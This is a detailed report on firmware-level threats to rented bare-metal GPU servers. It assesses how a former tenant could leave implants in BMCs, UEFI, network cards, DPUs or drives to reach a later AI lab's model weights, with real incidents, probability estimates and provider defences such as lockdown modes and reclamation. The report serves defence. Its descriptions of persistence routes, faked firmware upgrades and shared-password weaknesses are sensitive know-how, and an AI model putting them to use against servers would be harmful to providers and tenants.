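The flaw is a memory overflow in the code that lets a server load its operating system over the network. An attacker who can reach the server during a network boot can run code on it without a password, before any operating system loads. In a lab, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on. According to The Hacker News, an attacker can always crash the boot but must know the target's firmware build to run code. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) notes that the attack works only with certain network-boot configurations.

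The flaw can affect servers from many manufacturers. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, which supply UEFI firmware to many of them, all use EDK II extensively, as does Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version. A server is at risk if it has the unpatched code in its firmware and boots over the network in an affected configuration. Manufacturers are releasing fixed firmware one model at a time, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. Quarkslab's *PixieFail* described nine other flaws in the same network code, which has had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

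Bare-metal providers are especially exposed to this flaw because many boot servers over the network when preparing them for each new tenant. An attacker would need access to that network, perhaps through a neighbouring server or a compromised DPU. According to Slashdot, the attacker's code runs once but can install other code that runs at every boot. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported that, as of 2 December, no real attacks were known but exploit code was already public.

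An attacker may also be able to persist through UEFI configuration, without altering any firmware code, by using manufacturer-signed software to defeat Secure Boot. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists diagnostic shells and other tools from companies including Acer, ASUS and GIGABYTE. An administrator can use these tools to run unsigned code before the operating system starts, and CERT/CC warns that the resulting compromise can survive a reinstallation. Most of the companies listed are PC makers. Supermicro said the problem didn't apply to its products, while Dell, HPE and Lenovo had not replied.

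Erasing a rented server's drives would remove any UEFI application a former tenant had stored on them, but settings on the UEFI flash chip would remain. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) describes two applications that an attacker could subvert through a single stored setting. Microsoft's certificate covers both, so almost any UEFI computer will run them. The leftover setting would do nothing unless someone later ran one of these applications. Another CERT/CC note is more worrying because it concerns servers and PCs whose manufacturers put a UEFI shell in the flash chip itself. Someone who can change the boot entries may be able to start that shell despite Secure Boot. Both the shell and the changed entries would survive a disk wipe.

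### GPUs and the GPU baseboard

Tenants can often reach GPU firmware too, since NVIDIA provides update tools that run on the host. But NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a built-in root of trust and check NVIDIA's signature on their firmware when they start. NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers have a further root-of-trust chip on the GPU tray. To leave an implant, a tenant would need NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the signature check. Installing an older signed version with a known weakness might also work, if the GPU still accepted it.

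A GPU implant would be valuable to an attacker because model weights sit in GPU memory while the model runs. It could also reach host memory, because devices on the PCIe bus, which connects GPUs and network cards to the processors, can read and write that memory directly unless the IOMMU restricts them. Secure Blink's *UEFI Firmack Flaw Bypasses Early Boot DMA Protections* describes a flaw in this protection that opens host memory early in boot to an attacker with physical access or an already compromised PCIe device.

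No well-known public work shows an implant in a data-centre GPU's firmware that survived a change of tenant. Moore's study and NVIDIA's audit examined management controllers and didn't test GPU firmware. Jellyfish, a GPU rootkit published in 2015, ran in GPU memory rather than from firmware, so cutting the power would have removed it.

That absence is only weak evidence of safety. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, and the hardware is so expensive that few outside researchers can risk ruining a GPU. Findings can also stay private for years, as those from Rapid7's BMC tests did. Still, GPU firmware is probably harder to alter than BMC firmware, because the GPU checks the signature in its own hardware and an update tool on the host can't turn that check off.

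It is less certain that a former tenant's code can remain on the other chips on the GPU tray. An implant in the tray's management controller might interfere with updates or give false health reports, but there is no well-known public demonstration of that either.

### Network cards and DPUs

Some providers, such as Oracle, deliberately let tenants change network-card firmware. NVIDIA says its recent ConnectX cards accept only signed updates and check their firmware at start-up. However, a tenant can change many of a card's stored settings without changing the signed code.

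An implant in a network card could copy or alter any traffic that the tenant hadn't encrypted. In a GPU cluster, it may also have a more direct route to the model weights, because these cards read and write GPU memory directly. A card can also supply code that the main processor runs during start-up, although Secure Boot should reject that code if it is unsigned.

In 2010 the security researcher Guillaume Delugré showed that malicious network-card firmware can work by running his own firmware on a Broadcom card. That card had no effective signature check, so the result is weak evidence that the same attack would work on current ConnectX cards.

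A DPU is a complete computer, so an attacker can do more with it than with a simpler component. Whether a tenant can write to its storage depends mainly on how the provider has configured it. Root on the host can install a new operating system on a BlueField DPU in its ordinary mode, which NVIDIA's Zero Trust mode is meant to prevent. An implant on a DPU could watch or change network traffic and tamper with a new tenant's operating system image as it arrived. Public research now covers DPUs, including the BlueField-3 in Moore's comparison, but nobody appears to have published a test in which a DPU implant passed from one tenant to the next.

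Network cards and GPUs could also threaten the BMC. Many servers have an internal management bus that connects the BMC to network cards, GPUs, power supplies and drive backplanes. Moore found that this bus has no authentication. He also found memory overflows in the code the BMC uses to read each part's description of itself. A compromised network card might therefore be able to attack a BMC that the provider had just reflashed. In that case, reflashing the BMC alone might not be enough, and the order in which the provider cleaned the parts would matter.

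### Drives

A tenant with root access can send new firmware to a solid-state drive, because the NVMe standard, which most server drives follow, includes commands for it. The drive should reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but how well drives do this varies by manufacturer and model.

An implant in a drive could change data as the host reads or writes it, including the boot files of a newly installed operating system. It could also report that it had erased data while keeping a copy. If the host encrypts its data before sending it to the drive, the implant can do less because the drive receives only encrypted data, but the first boot files often have to stay unencrypted.

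Public evidence of working implants is stronger for drives than for GPUs. In 2013 Jonas Zaddach and colleagues altered the firmware of an ordinary hard disk so that it secretly replaced data during writes, which slowed the disk by less than 1 percent. They also showed that a remote attacker could exchange data with the altered disk. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called Equation had tools for rewriting the firmware of drives from many major manufacturers. Both cases show that the method works on older hard disks, but they don't establish that a tenant could use it on the solid-state drives in a current GPU server.

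### The components compared

In the table, "not shown" means that no well-known public work demonstrates it. It doesn't mean that anyone has shown it to be impossible.

| Component | Can host root reach its storage? | What should block an unauthorised write | What an implant could reach | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | Yes, if the in-band channel or a hardware bridge is open | Signature check, root of trust | Boot media, console, UEFI flash; host memory on some models | A harmless change survived a change of tenant in 2019; NVIDIA went from BMC to host in a lab |
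| BMC configuration | Often, through the same channel | Signature on the archive, which one vendor lacked | The same as BMC firmware, if the archive can run code | Moore showed persistence on about four generations; survival between tenants not shown |
| UEFI firmware | Updates and settings, but not the code directly | Flash lock, signed updates | Host memory, boot process; GPU memory through the operating system | Implants on PCs; NVIDIA changed UEFI settings from a BMC; survival between tenants not shown |
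| GPUs and baseboard | Often, through update tools | NVIDIA's signature, roots of trust | GPU memory; host memory unless the IOMMU blocks it | Persistent implant in a data-centre GPU not shown |
| Network cards | Often | Signed updates and start-up checks on recent cards | Network traffic, GPU memory, possibly the BMC | Altered firmware on an older Broadcom card; survival between tenants not shown |
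| DPUs | Depends on the mode the provider chooses | Zero Trust mode, signed boot software | Network and storage traffic, operating system images | Moore studied the BlueField-3; survival between tenants not shown |
| Drives | Yes, through standard commands | Manufacturer's signature | Stored data, boot files, erasure reports | Working implants on older hard disks; survival between tenants not shown |

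## Judging how likely a compromised server is

Attackers have hidden implants in firmware and exploited flaws in BMCs, but there is no well-known public case of an implant passing from one cloud tenant to the next. A lab judging its own risk has good evidence that the individual steps are possible, but no record of incidents from which to calculate a rate.

### iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's BMC

The clearest example of a BMC implant in a real attack is iLOBleed, which infected HPE's iLO 4. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, published its analysis in December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the company had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which an attacker hid in the BMC to survive operating system reinstalls. The attacker had disguised the implant as an iLO firmware module.

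When Amnpardaz discovered the implant, the attackers were using it to wipe the server's disks. They had set it to repeat the wipe at intervals, so an administrator who reinstalled the system would lose everything again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers were trying to hide their tracks, and called it "a blatant mistake" to use such expensive malware for something so easy to notice.

iLOBleed also faked its own removal. If an administrator tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant blocked the upgrade but produced the usual messages and log entries. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* explains that it even displayed the new version number in the web console. It failed to copy the console's appearance, which HPE had redesigned. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces a screenshot of an infected server that reports version 2.55 on the login page of version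 2.30. A provider that upgraded a returned server and then asked the BMC for its version would have got the right answer from an infected machine.

HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about which servers were at risk. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum, a customer posted a reply from HPE's support team saying that HPE had fixed the flaw in 2017 and that the newer iLO 5 was not affected. A user who claimed to work for Amnpardaz answered that the attacks had also affected fully patched servers, including some with iLO 5, although Amnpardaz had found the persistent implant only in iLO 4. An attacker could put older, vulnerable firmware back on a patched server. iLO 5 had a setting to prevent this, but it was off by default. HPE's reply doesn't address downgrades, so the Amnpardaz account is more convincing on that point, but an unsigned forum post is weak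 evidence that the attacks reached iLO 5.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or victims, and it is unclear how the implant first got onto the servers. The attackers may have exploited old iLO firmware over the network or started from a host they already controlled. Amnpardaz warned that someone with root access to the host, which a bare-metal tenant has, could infect the BMC even if the BMC's network cable was unplugged. But iLO 4 lacks the hardware root of trust that current GPU servers have, so the case is better evidence of what attackers want to do than of what they could do to a current machine.

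### Implants in UEFI firmware

Researchers have found a few other UEFI implants since LoJax in 2018. Dark Reading's *Rare 'CosmicStrand' UEFI Rootkit Swings into Cybercrime Orbit* lists MosaicRegressor, which the security company Kaspersky found in 2020, and MoonBounce, which Kaspersky reported in 2022.

Kaspersky's *More elusive and more persistent* (2022) dates the first appearance of MoonBounce, a firmware implant, to spring 2021 and attributes it "with considerable confidence" to APT41, a hacking group that Security Affairs describes as linked to China. Kaspersky found the implant at the end of 2021 in logs from its firmware scanner. The attackers had altered one component of the UEFI firmware so that it loaded their code during start-up, and the implant could survive a disk replacement. SecurityWeek reported that Kaspersky didn't know how the attackers had got it into the firmware.

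CosmicStrand is more puzzling because its known victims seem to have had little value to a spy. Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand* describes them as ordinary people who used Kaspersky's free antivirus software. All had motherboards from one of two manufacturers, which suggests the attackers exploited a flaw those boards shared. After Windows started, the implant contacted the attackers' server to download another program. Kaspersky attributed the implant to an unknown Chinese-speaking group but could not determine its purpose or how it had reached the machines.

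According to Arteching's *CosmicStrand malware found in Asus, Gigabyte motherboards*, some users said they had bought their infected computers from a second-hand reseller. If so, the implant may have passed from one owner to the next with the hardware, much as it could between tenants of a rented server. This is only weak evidence of such a transfer, because Kaspersky treated these accounts as unconfirmed and Arteching is a minor website.

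### The first BMC flaw in the US catalogue

CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, "based on evidence of active exploitation". Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue.

Eclypsium found the flaw and disclosed it in March 2025. MegaRAC trusts certain Redfish requests from its host, but it identified them by information the sender could forge. Someone on the network could therefore pose as the host and get full administrator access without a password. AMI's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. It affects MegaRAC versions before 12.7 in one series and before 13.5 in the other. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, the flaw affected products from HPE,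 Asus, ASRock and Lenovo.

CISA didn't say who had exploited the flaw, against whom or how often, and SecurityWeek found no public description of an attack. It is also unclear whether the attackers left implants or only used the BMCs to control servers. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run MegaRAC, but the company couldn't tell which versions they had, so the number of possible targets is uncertain.

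BMC attacks began before the catalogue entry. Moore says attackers were using JungleSec, ransomware that got onto servers through IPMI, in 2018, and he calls the iLO 4 flaw that HPE fixed in 2017 the most exploited iLO bug. The US government first warned about IPMI's design in July 2013, twelve years before the entry.

Reports of BMC attacks often rely on evidence of exposure. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, quotes the security company Lava as saying that attackers are getting into data centres through BMCs. Lava counted 36,872 BMCs reachable from the internet, about two thirds of which disclosed password hashes. Its testers got into some BMCs within minutes by guessing simple passwords. That shows how easy an attack could be, but not how many have happened. A high severity rating doesn't establish exploitation either. Ireland's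 cyber security agency, NCSC Ireland (2026), urged users to fix a critical flaw in Cisco's BMCs with the highest priority, although the flaw was not in the US catalogue at the time.

### The missing case of transfer between tenants

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in publicising a real case of firmware compromise spreading between tenants, but its post on bare-metal security for AI doesn't mention one. Moore's summary of the evidence for BMC exploitation doesn't include one either. It mentions that bare-metal providers disable the in-band channel, but they could be taking that precaution in response to research alone.

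The lack of a public case is only partly reassuring, because few people are in a good position to find one. A tenant usually can't read the BMC's flash chip, and security software on the host doesn't monitor what the BMC is running. The provider has better access but may not use it. In 2022 the Amnpardaz employee said there was no way to verify the firmware on an HPE server, and Amnpardaz then released its own scanner. A provider that reflashes every returned server without first examining the old firmware may remove an implant and never know it was there.

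Known implants were also discovered in ways that would not help much here. iLOBleed repeatedly destroyed its victims' disks. Kaspersky found MoonBounce with a UEFI firmware scanner that runs on its customers' computers. An implant that quietly copied model weights from a BMC would avoid both kinds of discovery. A provider that did find one might prefer not to disclose it.

The lack of reports is evidence against widespread attacks, but only weak evidence against a few careful ones. If each transfer had a 5 percent chance of being noticed and published, ten transfers would all remain secret about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), and fifty about 8 percent of the time. The 5 percent is a guess, but any similarly low figure supports the same conclusion.

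There are also reasons to think such attacks really are rare. An attacker who wants a particular lab's weights could steal an employee's login or recruit an insider instead of waiting for the lab to rent a compromised server. The attack makes more sense for someone who would accept any of several AI developers as a target, or who can influence which servers the target gets.

### An illustrative estimate

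In this invented example, an attacker rents 20 servers from a pool of 2,000, leaves an implant in each and returns them. One percent of the pool now has an implant. A lab then rents 128 servers, chosen at random from the pool.

Each server has a 99 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that all 128 are clean is 0.99^128, or about 28 percent. The lab therefore has about a 72 percent chance of getting at least one server with an implant. The exact figure is nearer 74 percent, because the lab can't draw the same server twice. On average, 1.3 of the lab's 128 servers would have an implant.

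If reclamation removes 95 percent of implants, 0.05 percent of servers still have one. The lab's chance of getting at least one of these among its 128 servers falls to 1 - 0.9995^128, or about 6 percent.

That 6 percent assumes that each removal succeeds or fails independently. In practice a provider runs the same procedure on every server, so it may well remove a particular implant from all of them or from none. If there is a 95 percent chance that the procedure works against this implant everywhere, the lab's risk falls to 5 percent of 72 percent, or 3.6 percent. But if the procedure fails, the risk is still the original 72 percent.

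The attack would not cost much. Renting 20 eight-GPU servers for one day uses 3,840 GPU-hours, which cost about $15,000 at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Each $1 change in that price changes the total by $3,840. The minimum lease length affects the total more than the hourly price does. The same servers would cost about $460,000 with a one-month minimum and $5.6 million with a one-year minimum. Developing the implant would be an additional expense.

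The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Share of pool with an implant before reclamation | Lab's risk if reclamation removes none | Lab's risk if it removes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| Pool of 500 servers | 4% | Over 99% | 23% |
| Pool of 10,000 servers | 0.2% | 23% | 1% |
| Half of the attempts to leave an implant succeed | 0.5% | 47% | 3% |
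| One attempt in ten succeeds | 0.1% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Attacker spends the same money on four-hour leases of 120 different servers | 6% | Over 99% | 32% |
| Lab rents only 8 servers | 1% | 8% | 0.4% |

The relevant pool may be much smaller than the provider's fleet. If other customers hold 1,500 of the 2,000 servers on long leases, the attacker and the lab both draw from the remaining 500. The length of the lab's lease has a smaller effect. Over a long lease, some servers will break down and the provider will replace them from the pool. If a lab that started with 128 servers receives 32 replacements, it has drawn 160 in total, and its risk rises from 72 to 80 percent without removal, or from 6 to 8 percent with it.

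### What nobody has measured

All of these figures assume that somebody is attacking the pool. The chance of that is the most important unknown, and no public data shows whether it is closer to one in ten or one in a thousand. If it were one in ten, the original 72 percent would fall to 7 percent and the 6 percent to 0.6 percent.

Nobody has published how often attempts to implant firmware on current GPU servers succeed either. The rate could be zero on a server with a closed in-band channel and sound signature checks, and close to 100 percent on one without these protections, since the same method would probably work on every identical machine. The share of implants that reclamation removes is also unknown, and the Cloudborne test, which covered one server, is too small to estimate it. Providers presumably know how large their pools are and how they assign servers, but a customer would have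 to ask them.

The estimate also covers only the chance that an implant is present. To steal weights, the implant would have to get from its own chip to the host or the GPUs and then send the data out, and either step could fail. But one compromised server may be enough, because the GPUs in one DGX B300 have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which can fit a complete copy of many models.

### Why a targeted attacker might not face random odds

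An attacker who knows which provider, site and server model a lab uses can rent from the same pool and return the machines shortly before the lab's lease begins. A small pool helps, as it did for Eclypsium's researchers at SoftLayer. In the extreme case, the attacker puts implants in 20 servers and the lab receives all of them. Even if reclamation had an independent 95 percent chance of removing each implant, the lab would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one server with a surviving implant (1 - 0.95^20).

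Other circumstances make a targeted attack harder. A large lab may rent a newly built cluster that no previous tenant could have compromised. Providers may also keep separate pools of servers for their biggest customers or check the identity of new customers.

How a provider assigns servers can matter as much as how it cleans them. GPU clusters need fast connections, so a provider may give each customer a block of neighbouring machines. Suppose the 2,000 servers are in one row, and the attacker's 20 and the lab's 128 are each a continuous block at a random position. The blocks overlap only about 7 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when the provider picks servers individually. But when they do overlap, the lab gets about 17 affected servers on average. The lower chance of overlap would not protect the lab from an attacker who could predict which block it would receive, because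 that attacker could put every implant there.

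## Stopping a tenant from changing firmware during the lease

A provider's first task is to keep tenants from changing firmware. If it succeeds, there is no firmware implant to find or remove, which protects the next tenant even if the provider cleans the server poorly.

NVIDIA's NICo software is a good example because NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes it as open source and its documentation covers failures as well as features. The operating principles in NVIDIA's *Overview* begin with "The machine is untrustworthy". In practice, NICo treats a tenant with root access as a possible attacker. According to NVIDIA's *Adding Support for New Hardware*, it locks the BMC before a tenant gets the machine and unlocks it when the lease ends or the machine needs reconfiguring.

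### Disabling the in-band interface

The KCS channel between host and BMC needs no login, so the simplest protection is to switch it off. Lenovo's *IPMI over Keyboard Controller Style (KCS) Access* describes three settings: on, off, and off except during firmware updates. The third setting opens the channel for a few minutes when Lenovo's tools need it. This suits a company that runs its own servers, but a tenant on a rented server might also be able to use the channel while it is open.

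Supermicro's *BMC Configuration Examples* lists four privilege levels for the channel, from administrator down to "callback", but only newer versions of the interface can disable the channel completely. Where the channel can't be disabled, a lower privilege level should still block the worst changes, since Moore found that BMC firmware generally reserves account changes and firmware updates for administrators. However, on two generations of HPE's iLO, an ordinary user's privileges are enough to permanently rewrite the identity data of the host's memory modules.

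Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that KCS on Oracle's servers "cannot be disabled" and that root on the host can change BMC settings through it. Oracle's cloud machines may differ from the servers it sells. A provider that can't disable KCS would have to depend more on cleaning its servers after each lease.

A provider is most likely to fail by overlooking a channel. Disabling KCS, for example, may leave open the Redfish link, HPE's own host channel or the hardware bridges in older ASPEED chips. Lenovo has a separate setting that stops the Redfish account used by its host tools from managing BMC users, restoring factory settings, or backing up and restoring the configuration. Blocking configuration restores matters because Moore used a restored configuration to keep code on one vendor's BMC.

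Tenants can no longer use any tool that reads sensors or updates firmware through the BMC, such as Lenovo's XClarity Essentials, which needs the KCS channel. They then have to ask the provider for new firmware and help with faulty hardware.

### Vendor lockdown modes

Lockdown modes block firmware changes through more than one channel. When an administrator turns on lockdown in Dell's BMC, iDRAC, the BMC rejects changes to firmware and most settings, whoever requests them. Dell's *iDRAC* support article says that power control, diagnostics and part replacement still work, and that the feature needs an Enterprise licence. Dell's *iDRAC9 System Lockdown* (2023) says that lockdown also covers some network cards, partly because cloud providers worried about customers installing their own firmware on them.

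Each manufacturer implements lockdown differently, so NICo needs different code for each. NVIDIA's *Redfish Endpoints Reference* notes separate handling for Dell, HPE and Supermicro. NVIDIA warns developers that if this code misreports a machine's status, the machine can get stuck or skip a required step. An operator would soon notice a stuck machine, but if the skipped step left a machine unlocked, the operator might not notice for the whole lease.

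Administrators also have to lift lockdown for maintenance. Dell describes unlocking and locking as "bookends" around the work, and an administrator who forgets to lock the server again leaves it unlocked. NVIDIA's *Known Issues in This Release* describes an upgrade of a network-management appliance that fails because iDRAC lockdown blocks the UEFI update. In NVIDIA's workaround, the administrator turns lockdown off over an internal link, using the BMC's root password.

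Lockdown can't stop someone who has the BMC password. NVIDIA's setup instructions for NICo use one BMC password for every host at a site. Moore explains that BMCs must store IPMI passwords in a recoverable form because the protocol requires the original password. A tenant who recovered the shared password from one BMC might be able to unlock others. NICo 2.1 reduces this risk by letting providers change BMC and UEFI passwords while a machine has no tenant.

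### Blocking network routes to the BMC

The provider also has to keep the tenant's ordinary network connection from reaching the BMC. An out-of-band network does this best when each BMC has its own switch port. Moore notes that some BMCs share a port with the host, so one set of switch rules has to serve both. An administrator can move a BMC between a dedicated port and a shared one with an IPMI command, which is another reason to close the in-band channel.

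An earlier version of NVIDIA's NICo documentation said that "the user cannot access the BMC" of a bare-metal host. NVIDIA's *FAQs* now say only that NICo restricts in-band access where the hardware allows it, and that network isolation depends on the site's layout. On servers without a managed DPU, NICo also supports a layout in which the BMC and the tenant's operating system share a network. NVIDIA says operators who choose this layout must add their own isolation in the switches. A lab whose provider uses NICo should therefore still ask which layout the provider has chosen.

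Switch rules can't block the internal network link between the host and the BMC, because its traffic never passes through a switch. NVIDIA lists the Redfish command that turns this link off among its build and test tools, outside core NICo. A vendor's lockdown mode may also disable the link, but the provider would have to test that on each model.

Without a route to the BMC, the tenant can't use the BMC's remote screen or virtual disks. As a partial replacement, NICo offers a serial console, which is a text connection to the machine. NICo's console service keeps its own connection to every host BMC. The tenant logs in to the service over SSH, and the service checks that the tenant currently holds the machine before passing text back and forth. Tenants need this console when their operating system fails to start, because NICo doesn't detect such failures.

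The console service also saves the output in the provider's logs, so a tenant should avoid printing passwords or keys to the console. Because the service connects to every BMC, anyone who broke into it could threaten the whole site.

### Locking UEFI settings

NICo's lock on UEFI settings should prevent a tenant from changing the boot order or Secure Boot. NICo also sets a different UEFI password on each machine. The password is useful because a tenant with a serial console may be able to open the UEFI setup screens at start-up.

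NVIDIA has tested the UEFI password feature only on Dell, Lenovo and NVIDIA machines. On others, NICo logs a warning and continues. NVIDIA has also tried NICo on HPE and Supermicro servers, so some machines that NICo manages may have no UEFI password.

Locked settings can make a tenant's server somewhat slower. For a server with a BlueField DPU, NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) recommends turning off most of the processor's sleep states and running memory at its maximum speed. A tenant who can't change these settings depends on the provider to choose them well.

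The UEFI lock also depends on the BMC. NVIDIA's researchers found a direct route from the BMC to the UEFI flash that bypasses the setup screens and their password.

### Signed updates and older versions

If a tenant can still reach an update interface, the signature check is the last barrier. It affects only tenants who want to install modified firmware, because the manufacturer's official firmware passes. But Moore and Binarly found flawed checks in several BMCs, and even a perfect check accepts an old official version with a known security hole.

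Downgrade protection prevents anyone from reinstalling an older, vulnerable firmware version. The component stores a minimum version number and rejects any firmware below it. The manufacturer raises the minimum after fixing a serious flaw. The number has to be stored somewhere the host can't rewrite, such as in fuses, which the chip can change only once.

Downgrade protection fails if the manufacturer doesn't raise the minimum firmware version, or if the feature is optional and nobody turns it on, as could happen with HPE's iLO 5. Dell's lockdown mode also prevents downgrades, though presumably only while it is on.

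Enforcing a minimum firmware version has greater drawbacks than requiring signatures. A lab may want to keep using the older network-card version with which it tested its training software. If the minimum is stored in fuses, the provider can't return to an earlier version either, even if the new one has a serious fault. That gives manufacturers and providers a reason to delay raising the minimum, which leaves the older version usable for longer.

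### Network cards

NVIDIA's network cards have their own lock, which NVIDIA's *Secure Host* describes. While the lock is on, the host can't update the card's firmware or change its stored settings without a 64-bit key.

NVIDIA's *SuperNIC Lockdown Key Management* explains how NICo handles these keys for Ethernet cards. NICo calculates each card's key from a site-wide secret, the card's network address and the machine's ID, using HKDF-SHA256, a standard method of deriving keys. Someone who learns one card's key can't work out the site secret or any other card's key. NICo can recalculate the keys, so it doesn't need to store them. For maintenance, an agent on the host unlocks the card and locks it again afterwards. NICo then checks the lock before releasing the machine to a tenant.

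NVIDIA warns in the NICo guide that if a provider lost the site secret, a locked card would need physical replacement. The company's firmware-tools manual describes a less drastic fix, in which a technician fits a jumper to the card and reinstalls the firmware. Even so, a site with 1,000 servers and eight cards in each would have 8,000 cards to repair by hand. NICo also has no way to change the site secret, even if a provider suspects it has leaked.

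Providers can include the tenant's ID in the calculation, so that a key leaked during one lease won't unlock the card in the next. But NICo then needs its database to recalculate the key, so losing the database could leave cards locked.

InfiniBand cards, which connect GPUs in many large clusters, may not have the same protection. NVIDIA's *Infiniband NIC and port selection*, a NICo design note, says tenants can install and use the card's firmware tools when there is no firmware lock. It discusses reading a card's properties and doesn't mention altering its firmware. Still, a provider that has locked its Ethernet cards should check whether its InfiniBand cards are locked too.

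### Hiding the DPU's management side

In NVIDIA's Zero Trust mode, the DPU looks like an ordinary network card to the tenant, who cannot access its management functions. The provider manages the DPU through the DPU's own BMC.

On a BlueField, the provider can enforce this separation with settings that deny the host permission to update firmware or reach the flash chip. Another setting closes RShim, an internal channel from the host to the DPU's processor. A provider can misconfigure these settings, or restore access for a repair and forget to remove it. NVIDIA's 2026 guide also tells administrators to use the same BMC root password on every DPU that the software manages, so one leak could expose them all.

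The tenant can't run its own software on the DPU, and it also gives up some privacy. The same guide includes instructions for installing NVIDIA's Argus service, which examines the host's memory from the DPU. Argus can list new processes, trace network connections and record hashes of running programs without any software on the host. NVIDIA designed it to detect attacks, but a lab should assume that whoever controls the DPU may be able to read host memory, including any model weights there.

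### Separate hardware at AWS, Google and Microsoft

The largest cloud companies have put their own chips between the tenant and the firmware, so protection depends less on settings. AWS's Nitro System moves networking, storage and management onto separate cards, and a security chip on the main board controls access to the server's firmware storage. According to AWS, the hardware blocks the main processors from writing to that storage, so even a tenant with root access can't install firmware, including official versions. AWS installs updates itself.

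Google's Titan chip sits between the boot flash and the first component that reads from it, such as the BMC, and holds the machine in reset at start-up while it checks the firmware. Google's public description mainly covers this verification, so it is better evidence that altered firmware won't run at the next start than that a tenant can't write it to the flash.

Microsoft's Project Cerberus uses a microcontroller that intercepts the host's access to the flash chip, so it can block unauthorised writes and check the chip's contents before the server starts. Microsoft published the design through the Open Compute Project, a group that shares hardware designs, and intended it for other components as well as the main board.

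Nitro and Cerberus look stronger than a lockdown mode because a command that the host fails to block still has to get past a separate chip. But each chip protects only the firmware storage behind it, so drives and GPUs, which have their own, need separate protection. The chips also run firmware that may have flaws, and Binarly's bypass of Supermicro's root of trust shows that adding a security chip doesn't guarantee protection. Tenants also give up any choice of firmware and must largely trust the provider's description of the hardware.

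### What a tenant can see

A tenant can look for signs of most of these controls without trying to defeat them.

| Control | Sign that it is on | Why the sign may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| In-band interface disabled | IPMI tools on the host can't reach the BMC | The driver may be missing, or another channel may be open |
| Vendor lockdown | The provider shows the BMC's lockdown status | The tenant usually can't read it directly |
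| Network routes blocked | The BMC's address doesn't answer from the host | The tenant may have the wrong address |
| UEFI settings locked | The setup screens ask for a password or refuse changes | The BMC may still be able to change the settings |
| Network card locked | NVIDIA's tool reports "HW access is disabled" | Other cards may be unlocked |
| DPU isolated | The host sees only a standard network card | An internal channel may still be open |
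| Signed updates and downgrade protection | The manufacturer documents them for the installed version | An optional setting may be off |

Even a reliable sign that a control is on shows only its current state. A provider may have turned the control on last month, after years of leasing the server without it. NVIDIA's *Managed Host State Diagrams* show that when a machine leaves NICo's management, NICo disables lockdown, unlocks the network cards it manages, resets UEFI settings and clears the UEFI password. If another operator then rents the server out without locks before it returns to NICo, the next tenant will find every control on and no evidence that they were ever off.

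An implant from that period could also misreport a setting, much as iLOBleed faked a firmware upgrade. Lockdown protects whatever firmware is already installed, so if a former tenant altered the BMC before the provider locked it, the current tenant can't replace the altered image.

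## Cleaning and reflashing a server between tenants

A provider's locks cover only certain channels, and only while the locks are enabled. During reclamation, the provider has to remove whatever got past them. It usually can't tell which returned servers a tenant has altered, so it has to treat every server the same way.

### NICo's release sequence

When a tenant releases a server, NICo restarts it into a discovery image, a temporary operating system that runs a cleanup program called Scout. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes the sequence.

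| Step | What NICo does | Effect on firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery image | Restarts the host into the temporary operating system | None |
| Return to the admin network | Moves the DPU off the tenant's networks and waits for confirmation | Changes the DPU's network configuration only |
| Measurement | Collects boot measurements, if the site uses attestation | Checks some firmware but doesn't change it |
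| Drive erasure | Sends a secure-erase command for each section of each NVMe drive; also erases hard disks | None |
| Memory-overwrite check | Confirms that a request to overwrite memory is on | Reads one UEFI setting |
| InfiniBand cleanup | Resets the InfiniBand devices | No rewrite described |
| Restart and TPM clear | Restarts the server through Redfish and clears the TPM where the hardware allows | Applies pending UEFI settings |
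| Inventory | Checks the server's parts and firmware versions | Reads version numbers |
| Return to the pool | Marks the server as ready | None |

None of these steps rewrites firmware. NVIDIA's overview of the server lifecycle includes "firmware integrity revalidation", but the only firmware checks in the detailed sequence are the comparison of version numbers and the optional measurement. Attestation is off by default, so a site that keeps the defaults relies on version numbers. A site that turns attestation on can still choose a permissive mode, in which the site's own policy determines how much a bad measurement matters.

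NVIDIA lists reflashing only among the manual procedures that it tells operators to apply if their site's policy requires them. A provider can therefore follow NICo's standard procedure fully and never overwrite firmware that a tenant has modified. The manual procedures also include a full power drain, which clears anything held only in memory.

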